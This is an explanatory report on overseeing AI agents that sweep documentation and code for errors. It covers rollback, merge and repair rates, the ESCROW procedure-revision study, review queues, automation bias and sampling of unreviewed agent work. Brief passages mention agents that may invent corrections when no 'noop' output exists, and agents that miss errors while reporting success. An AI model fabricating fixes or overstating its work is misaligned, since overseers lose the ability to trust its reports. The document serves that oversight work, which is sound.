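Rollback means returning to the earlier version after a bad correction. Version history lets a team undo the original edit, but this doesn't remove copies that other agents have since made in new files. Version history also doesn't help if the correction disabled the tool needed to undo it, as happened in Amazon's DynamoDB outage. A team can test its rollback by reversing a recent correction in a copy of the repository, regenerating any files that depend on it and running the usual checks. GitHub doesn't mention such tests in its posts about its agents. Small pull requests with one purpose should at least make it easier to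 reverse a correction without removing unrelated good changes.

### A trial period with reports only

Before a team lets an agent change anything, it can have the agent only report problems, and team members can check each finding by hand. This measures precision without putting any files at risk. One GitHub agent compares the documentation of 37 code packages with the code every day and only opens an issue. Its first scan in a September run included false alarms about five packages, which the agent removed before reporting.

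The trial has to be long enough to show how often the agent makes mistakes. GitHub's Blog Auditor, which also only reports, had completed six audits by January 2026. Even if all six were successful, its error rate could still be almost 40%. A sweep agent should also prepare its edits during the trial, because accurate findings don't show that it can edit files cleanly.

### When to stop

A team that repeats an audit until it finds nothing has to decide how many clean passes are enough. Calboreanu recommends two consecutive clean passes but stopped after one because another full audit would have been expensive. Suppose one defect is left and each pass has a 60% chance of finding it. A single pass would miss it 40% of the time, and two in a row would both miss it 16% of the time. If the model can't recognise the defect, repeating the same audit won't find it, so it's better to use a different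 model or reading order for the second pass.

A scheduled sweep never finishes, because other work keeps changing the files. After two clean passes, a team could run it weekly instead of nightly, then return to nightly runs if findings reappear. The team should also decide in advance what would suspend the agent, such as two wrong corrections in a month. GitHub's tool has settings that end a job's schedule after a chosen time or enforce a pause between runs.

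A failed run shouldn't count as a clean pass, because some of the work may not have happened. Of the logs that Khelifi and colleagues collected, 31.7% came from failed runs. Some of those runs failed through no fault of the agent, because the language model service rejected the login. GitHub's agent for removing unused functions failed in three of five recent runs. In its post, GitHub presents this as sensible caution but also describes the failures as errors in the agent's logic, so it is hard to tell whether they reflect caution or a malfunction.

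An agent that deliberately takes no action should say so. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists an output for this, "noop" (short for "no operation"), which is always available. Without it, an agent instructed to make a correction may invent one. The jsweep run of 11 September 2026 ended with a noop after less than eight minutes. GitHub's post, which lists Copilot as its author, treats this as a sign that the helper agent did its job well. But nobody reports having checked whether the file needed cleaning, so the agent may have missed something. A team can check for misses by having a person review a random sample of the files the agent left unchanged.

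### GitHub's merge rates

In January 2026, GitHub published merge counts for its documentation agents and for agents that improve code. Peli de Halleux, a Microsoft researcher, gives the figure for an agent that prepares version numbers and changelog entries. The last column shows the range of true merge rates compatible with each count, assuming the pull requests were independent.

| Agent's task | Merged | Share | 95% range |
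|---|---|---|---|
| Update documentation | 57 of 59 | 97% | 88–99% |
| Maintain the glossary | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| Shorten documentation | 88 of 103 | 85% | 77–91% |
| Version numbers and changelog | 22 of 28 | 79% | 60–90% |
| Review use of outside code modules | 58 of 74 | 78% | 68–86% |
| Analyse types | 19 of 25 | 76% | 57–89% |
| Improve general quality | 25 of 40 | 62% | 47–76% |
| Test documentation as a new user | 9 of 21 | 43% | 24–63% |
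| Maintain slide decks | 2 of 5 | 40% | 12–77% |

In these figures, agents with narrow tasks seem to do better than those with open-ended ones. The documentation updater and the glossary agent together had 67 of 69 pull requests merged, compared with 36 of 66 for the general quality, new-user and slide deck agents. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

But this comparison depends on which tasks count as narrow. Preparing version numbers is a very narrow task, yet that agent's merge rate was almost the same as that of the agent that reviews outside code modules, which is a fairly open task. The slide deck agent also has a narrow subject, but it had only five pull requests, too few to estimate its merge rate reliably. A clear standard may matter more than a narrow task. Updating documentation covers a lot of ground, but its standard is clear because the text has to match the code.

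The type of file the glossary agent edits may also explain its results. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that changes to documentation, build settings and continuous integration (the automated building and testing of new code) generally merge more easily than more complex or subjective changes, so the agent might have scored well even with a vaguer task.

The counts also measure different things. The type, module, quality and new-user agents didn't write their own pull requests. For example, 57 reports from Typist led to 22 issues and then to 25 pull requests, so reports that nobody acted on don't lower its merge rate. The glossary agent had no such filter. GitHub also doesn't separate rejected pull requests from those that expired or were still waiting.

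The people who merged these changes largely belonged to the project that built the agents, and GitHub offers the tool to customers. They know the code well, which makes them good reviewers, but they also have a reason to want the agents to succeed. The figures show that the project found many of the changes acceptable, but another team might not have.

### A later figure of 82 out of 82

GitHub (2026) later reported results from Aspire, a Microsoft product for building distributed applications. After each change to Aspire merges, an agent decides whether users need new documentation and, if so, drafts it. The agent works under limits similar to a sweep agent's, though it isn't one because it runs after merges instead of on a schedule. It can access only two repositories, opens only draft pull requests, and asks someone who reviewed the original change to review the documentation.

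From 3 May to 2 June 2026, the agent ran 396 times and opened 82 pull requests. All 82 merged, half of them within about 45 hours of the product change. An earlier version had 9 of its 69 pull requests closed without merging because it wrote documentation for internal changes that users would never see. The team then gave it a stricter definition and examples of changes to ignore.

GitHub concludes from the 100% merge rate that the agent makes the right choices about what to document. The reviewers knew the features, so their approval is better evidence than approval from someone who didn't. But a reviewer can correct a draft before merging it, and the draft still counts as a success. The merge rate also leaves out the other 314 runs, so it would still be 100% even if 20 of those changes had needed documentation.

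### What would say more than a merge rate

A wrong correction can be merged because the reviewer checked it against the same outdated page as the agent, or because nobody reviewed it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 61.4% of pull requests from agents had no recorded human review.

*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) looked at what happened to documentation after agents had edited it. In 102 of 119 files, people deleted no more lines than the agents had added. Where agents had added more lines than people deleted, an average of 86.8% of the added lines remained. The text may have been good, but errors also remain when nobody reads the text. In 41 files people deleted nothing, and the study raises doubts about how closely anyone had read them.

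Later fixes and reversals are more informative, because somebody had to find a fault. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether 4,505 merged pull requests from agents were repaired by another pull request within 30 days. For 22.9% of them, a later fix changed at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each fix repaired the earlier change or merely touched the same file, and people checked a sample of its judgments. Only 4.5% of the 4,505 pull requests had a confirmed repair, so counting every later fix to the same file would have overestimated the repair rate about fivefold.

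Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' pull requests needed a repair, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% range 1.10 to 2.39). The data come from popular projects and cover all kinds of changes, not just maintenance. They end in July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The true repair rates are probably higher for both groups, because the search missed slower repairs and repairs made in other files.

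One team would struggle to detect such a difference. With 60 merged corrections, it would see an average of about 2.2 repairs at one rate and 1.4 at the other. A low repair rate for documentation may also mean that nobody has noticed the errors.

Errors that reach users are closer to what a team cares about. In the timeout example, the team could count support requests from programmers whose software waited 60 seconds for an answer. These requests arrive late, and most users never complain. A falling count is useful evidence of fewer errors only if about as many people are using the documentation as before.

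The most direct measure is the number of defects before and after each sweep. A person could check the same kind of random sample each month, say 200 statements, and estimate how many are wrong. Unlike counts of findings or merged pull requests, this estimate would include errors that the agent missed or added. Checking takes time, and if only 1% of statements are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about two errors, so the team would need several months of samples to see a trend.

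### ESCROW, a measured test

Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, tested guarded maintenance by measuring whether the maintained artifacts worked better. They work at the bank BMO, where an agent audits the pay slips, tax forms and other documents that people submit with mortgage applications. The agent follows more than 100 written procedures, which a language model derived from 78 policy documents. ESCROW periodically revises these procedures:

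1. It turns reviewers' corrections, policy changes and past failures into test cases with known answers.
2. Several copies of a model each study a different batch of cases and propose edits. ESCROW drops edits that too few of them proposed.
3. A model rewrites the procedures, and the audit agent tries them on the current cases and on a sample of cases that earlier revisions had solved.
4. ESCROW rejects the revision if the success rate in any category of cases falls more than 5% below its level at the start of the run.
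5. Among the remaining revisions, it keeps those with the best combinations of accuracy and cost.

The limit applies to each category because a good average can hide a loss in one of them. If the agent starts with 80% success on unusual cases, every revision must reach at least 76% on them, however much it improves on routine cases. ESCROW compares each revision with the fixed starting point. If it compared each one only with the revision before, ten losses of 5% in a row could reduce 80% to 48%.

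In one run, ESCROW rejected 4 of 9 revisions for this reason, although their overall accuracy and cost would have qualified them. On 210 new cases, the final procedures scored 80.0%, compared with 71.0% for those from AutoSkill, the best competing method, and 60.0% for those that experts had edited by hand. A case counted as solved if at least one of three attempts was right, so these figures overstate how often a single audit would be correct. The ranking was the same with one attempt.

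The category limit's contribution is less clear. In a smaller experiment, the score was 76.2% with the 5% limit, 74.8% when no loss was allowed and 74.3% with no limit. The margins of error are several times as large as these differences, so the results don't establish that the limit raises the average. It may still be worthwhile if it protects an important category.

The evidence for rechecking old cases is much stronger. Shu and colleagues replayed two months of feedback in four rounds. When ESCROW didn't keep the cases it had already solved, its success rate on past cases fell from 85.7% to about 70%, because later revisions undid earlier fixes. When it kept them and tested each revision against a sample, the rate stayed near 84%. The final difference was 13.8 percentage points, with a range from 10 to 18. On cases that neither version had seen, the difference was only 3.3 points and could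 have been chance, so rechecking didn't clearly make the agent better at new cases.

Shu and colleagues tested their own system on confidential documents, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. The repeated testing also takes a lot of resources, and they call it the method's main bottleneck.

A team could apply the same idea to documentation by saving each confirmed correction as a test for later sweeps. For the timeout, the test should check that the reference and the guide match the code, not that both contain 30. Otherwise, if the team later changes the limit to 45, the test will still require 30.

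## How should escalated findings reach people?

Suppose a company's sweep agents escalate 120 findings a day, and a person needs 10 minutes to decide each one, or 20 hours for all of them. If the reviewers have six hours a day between them, they can decide 36 findings, which leaves 84 undecided.

If the reviewers take findings in order, the queue grows by 84 a day. After five working days it holds 420, and a new finding waits almost 12 working days for an answer. If they try to clear the queue every day, each finding gets 3 minutes instead of 10. If they review 36 a day and drop the rest, nobody ever looks at 70% of the findings.

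### What happened at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

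| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Pull requests that did get a comment took longer. At the peak, the slowest tenth of them took at least 114 hours from first commit to merge. In 2026 the figure was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the increase. Average delays across the company looked better because more pull requests were merged without a comment.

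The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that neither measure would reveal unnoticed errors, which are what a sweep looks for. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully.

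Something similar seems to be happening in open-source AI projects, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review became less common as signs of automation increased. Pull requests with traces of AI were reviewed less often than others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for most of the gap.

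### Four ways to shorten the queue

Grouping findings by cause reduces the number of decisions. If an error in one reference page has spread to 12 other pages, a person has to answer only one question. Suppose the 120 findings have 40 causes, and each group takes 12 minutes because there is more to read. The total time falls from 20 hours to 8. Grouping by type helps much less, since 40 unrelated wrong dates still require 40 decisions. If a group includes a finding with a different cause, the reviewer's answer could be applied where it doesn't fit, so the reviewer should be able to remove items from a group.

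One sensible way to rank findings is by the expected harm that reviewing each one prevents per minute of the reviewer's time. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that the reviewer decides correctly.

| Finding | Chance it is real | Harm if left | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step for restoring a database | 50% | 1,000 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 |
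| Outdated price in an internal note | 95% | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 47.5 |
| Missing option in a setup guide | 90% | 200 minutes | 10 minutes | 18 |

The least certain finding comes first because a mistake there would do the most damage. The agent shouldn't be the only source of harm estimates, since the severity labels in Song's experiment barely separated real errors from false alarms. Ranking doesn't shorten the queue, so findings at the bottom may stay there indefinitely unless the agent closes them after a fixed period and records why.

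A stricter reporting threshold can help people catch more errors, even though the agent reports fewer. Suppose 40 of the 120 findings are real. If reviewers pick 36 at random, they will see about 12 real errors. If a stricter agent sends only 36 findings and 24 are real, they will see all 24. They will miss the 16 real errors that never reach the queue, compared with about 28 before.

Automatic tests are often not a strict enough filter for deciding which fixes to show people. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool at Meta that writes code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Programmers see a change only if it passes automatic checks or the reviewer approves it. With the best of the three models, programmers still applied about 29% of the changes they saw, though this count misses some that they reworked first.

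The company can also produce fewer new artifacts. If findings rise in proportion to output, getting from 120 findings to 36 by this method alone would require cutting output by 70%. A smaller cut may be enough if the company also uses the other methods. If grouping leaves 60 decisions and a stricter bar leaves 45, a 20% cut leaves 36. GitHub's Issue Monster already does this when it stops assigning tasks because too many drafts are open.

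Slower production may be less of a loss than it seems. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a study in which the extra work of reviewing offset the gain in output from AI. Companies disagree about whether people should review code at all, and one, StrongDM, forbids it in its instructions to agents.

### What an escalated finding should contain

A reviewer who has to open three files and search the version history will need much more than 10 minutes. The agent has already done that work, so it should pass on the results. For the timeout, an escalation might look like this:

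| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the team intend to cut the request timeout from 60 to 30 seconds? (Yes / No / I don't know) |
| Conflicting passages | Service code: 30 seconds. API reference: 60 seconds. Setup guide: 60 seconds. |
| Evidence for 30 | The code has contained 30 since 3 March. In a test today, the service gave up on a slow request after 30 seconds. |
| Evidence for 60 | The code contained 60 until a pull request called "Tidy connection settings", whose description doesn't mention the timeout. The reference still has 60. The guide's author copied the reference, so the guide isn't separate evidence. |
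| Proposed change | If yes, put 30 in both documents. If no, restore 60 in the code. Both edits are ready. |
| What depends on it | Customers' programs that wait 60 seconds, and two sample programs in the guide. |
| If nobody answers | All three files stay as they are. After two working days, the question goes to the service's other maintainer. After five, it goes on the agenda of the team's weekly meeting. |

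The question comes first because someone who remembers the change can answer it in seconds. It is about what the team intended, the only thing the agent couldn't find out. "Approve this correction?" would be a worse question, because a busy person can say yes without thinking about which number is right. If the person answers "I don't know", the question should go to someone else.

The agent should never treat silence as approval. Leaving the files alone is usually the safest default, but if a sweep finds a working password on a public page, the agent should hide the page first and then ask. The escalation should link to the exact versions of the files that the agent read, in case one changes before the answer arrives.

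### Do people catch the errors they receive?

Two common problems, automation bias and alert fatigue, can undermine a review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This leads reviewers to approve wrong corrections. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop reading alerts after receiving too many, especially if most are false, so reviewers ignore correct findings.

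There is less direct evidence about alert fatigue among people who review AI's work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* warns that high volume can cause fatigue and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Silent approvals rose at the company He and colleagues studied, which fits this explanation, but reviewers there may also have relied on the AI reviews or seen less reason to comment.

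Automation bias is easier to test in an experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that were presented as taken by an AI from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some wrong on purpose. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a number from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

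Some of a sweep's findings also require background knowledge, and rewards may not make up for a lack of it. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference, though it was only £0.75.

Beck and colleagues also asked half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra effort seems to have discouraged corrections in general, including those to figures that were already right.

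Experts working on familiar tasks appear to be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on realistic tasks, and the three other studies that did so found a much weaker bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public gave up their own answer for wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. These results support sending each finding to the person who knows the files best, even if someone else is free sooner.

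Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from doctors' checks of AI-written medical notes. *For the record*, a review of research on such notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 consultations, clinicians changed facts such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions much more often than style.

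Reviewers don't catch everything. *For the record* points out that omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. Reviewers also differ in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, and 14.9% of the notes received no edits.

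These results may be too optimistic for sweeps. A doctor who has just treated the patient can compare the note with what happened, but someone reviewing a sweep's findings often has only the text the agent selected.

### Does a proposed fix help the reviewer?

Meta tested the effect of showing AI-proposed fixes to code reviewers in two randomized trials in late 2024. In the first, reviewers who left a comment saw the AI's fix below it, and code changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. In the second trial, the tool hid the fix from reviewers unless they opened it, and the researchers detected no slowdown. Code authors, who still saw the fixes, accepted about a fifth of them in both trials. The trials didn't measure whether reviewers missed more errors when they could see a fix.

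AI advice can also draw attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received reviews written by a language model found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes another risk but doesn't test it. If an agent links a change to the wrong issue and the change's author accepts the link, later agents will summarise the change incorrectly and choose the wrong reviewers.

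The best argument for including a fix is that it saves effort. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment corrected less when they had to supply the right value themselves. If approving the agent's choice takes one click and rejecting it means writing a new edit, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. The timeout escalation includes an edit for each answer so that neither takes more work. The tool could also hide the edits until the person has read the evidence and chosen an answer. This would reduce the influence of the agent's preference, but nobody appears to have tested it for sweeps.

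### Agents detect, people judge

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC) that assigns each part of an audit to agents, people or both. Auditors used it to test a shopping chatbot by trying to provoke harmful or false answers.

| Activity | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to test | Suggest messages | Select, edit or write messages |
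| Read the chatbot's answers | No role | Decide whether to continue |
| Identify failures | Flag possible failures and rate their severity | Confirm or dismiss each one |
| Write the report | Draft it | Edit and submit it |
| Combine reports | Group them | No role |
| Decide which failures matter | No role | Decide |

Seventy-one students, most with no experience of this kind of testing, worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them. With the agents, the average success rate of their attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of approaches. But the students decided whether their own attempts had succeeded, and with the agents they also saw another opinion, so some of the increase may reflect a change in how they judged success. Park and colleagues recommend that independent experts rate the same conversations without knowing whether agents were involved.

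The students contributed less to the later steps than the design intended. The Detector, the agent that identifies failures, flagged 275 of 310 attempts, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those cases. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits, and one student reported hardly thinking about the AI-drafted reports. However, the students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, so they can't have accepted every flag as a real failure. Many apparently kept the Detector's label on attempts they judged unsuccessful.

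The suggested test messages left the students more to do, because they still had to choose one and see how the chatbot responded. Even so, six students reported that the suggestions narrowed their own ideas. Park and colleagues conclude that giving people the final decision isn't enough if an agent has already done most of the reasoning. This is a reason for a sweep to present the evidence for both sides instead of a verdict.

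Four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online retail then examined the results and disagreed about what to look at first. One wanted to start with the most severe failures, another with the most frequent type, and a third with anything involving privacy or fairness. A team should therefore agree on a ranking before its agent applies one. HAAC also keeps both judgments visible when the Detector and the auditor disagree, which would help a team notice if its agent is often wrong.

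### Checking work that nobody escalated

People who see only escalated findings never see the agent's confident mistakes. Wrong corrections that the agent classified as safe take effect without review, and errors it failed to detect stay in the files. The team should therefore reserve part of its review time for a random sample of automatic corrections and of pages that the sweep marked as clean.

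Suppose the team reserves 6 of its 36 daily reviews, three for corrections and three for clean pages. After 20 working days, it has checked 60 of each. If 5% of the automatic corrections are wrong, there is about a 95% chance that the 60 checked corrections include at least one wrong one. If 0.21% of the statements on clean pages are wrong, as in the earlier example, and each page contains 20 statements, the 60 pages should contain two or three errors.

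An ordinary program should draw the sample, because an agent would probably leave out the items it is wrongly sure about. Reviewers should read a clean page before they see the agent's verdict. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to monitor the code that people no longer read.

The team can also test its reviewers by occasionally queueing a finding whose correct answer it already knows. If reviewers approve 4 of 20 deliberately wrong corrections, their approval is weaker evidence than the team may have assumed. Reviewers should know that such tests occur, and a program must prevent the planted corrections from taking effect.

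### Turning answers into rules

Suppose the maintainer answers that the cut to 30 seconds was intentional. The agent corrects both documents and records the answer, the reason, the date and the maintainer's name. Without this record, the agent might ask again if a later sweep finds an old page with 60 seconds.

The answer might also support a more general rule, such as "for request timeouts, the documents follow the code". But one answer is weak support, because the next time a timeout is cut, it may be by accident. Under a narrower rule, the agent would correct the documents only if the pull request that changed the timeout gives a reason, and would otherwise ask. Before adopting the rule, the team can apply it to past escalations and check whether it gives the same answers people did.

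Rules can reduce the queue considerably. Suppose 9 of the 36 daily answers lead to a rule, and each rule prevents one finding a week. Each five-day week then adds 45 rules, which together prevent 9 findings a day. Findings would fall from 120 to 36 a day after nine or ten weeks. This estimate is optimistic, since many rules will rarely apply and other work will raise new questions.

A second person should approve each rule, because a bad rule repeats one person's mistake everywhere it applies. Each rule also needs an owner and a review date, because rules go out of date. If a sampled correction is wrong, the team should check whether a rule caused it and, if so, recheck the other corrections made under that rule.

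The practitioners in the HAAC study wanted to repeat a successful attack after a fix to see whether the fix had worked. Park and colleagues recommend saving what this requires, including the steps, the basis for the judgment and the versions of the agents involved. A team that saves the same details with each escalation can test a new model or new instructions on questions it escalated earlier, much as ESCROW retests solved cases.
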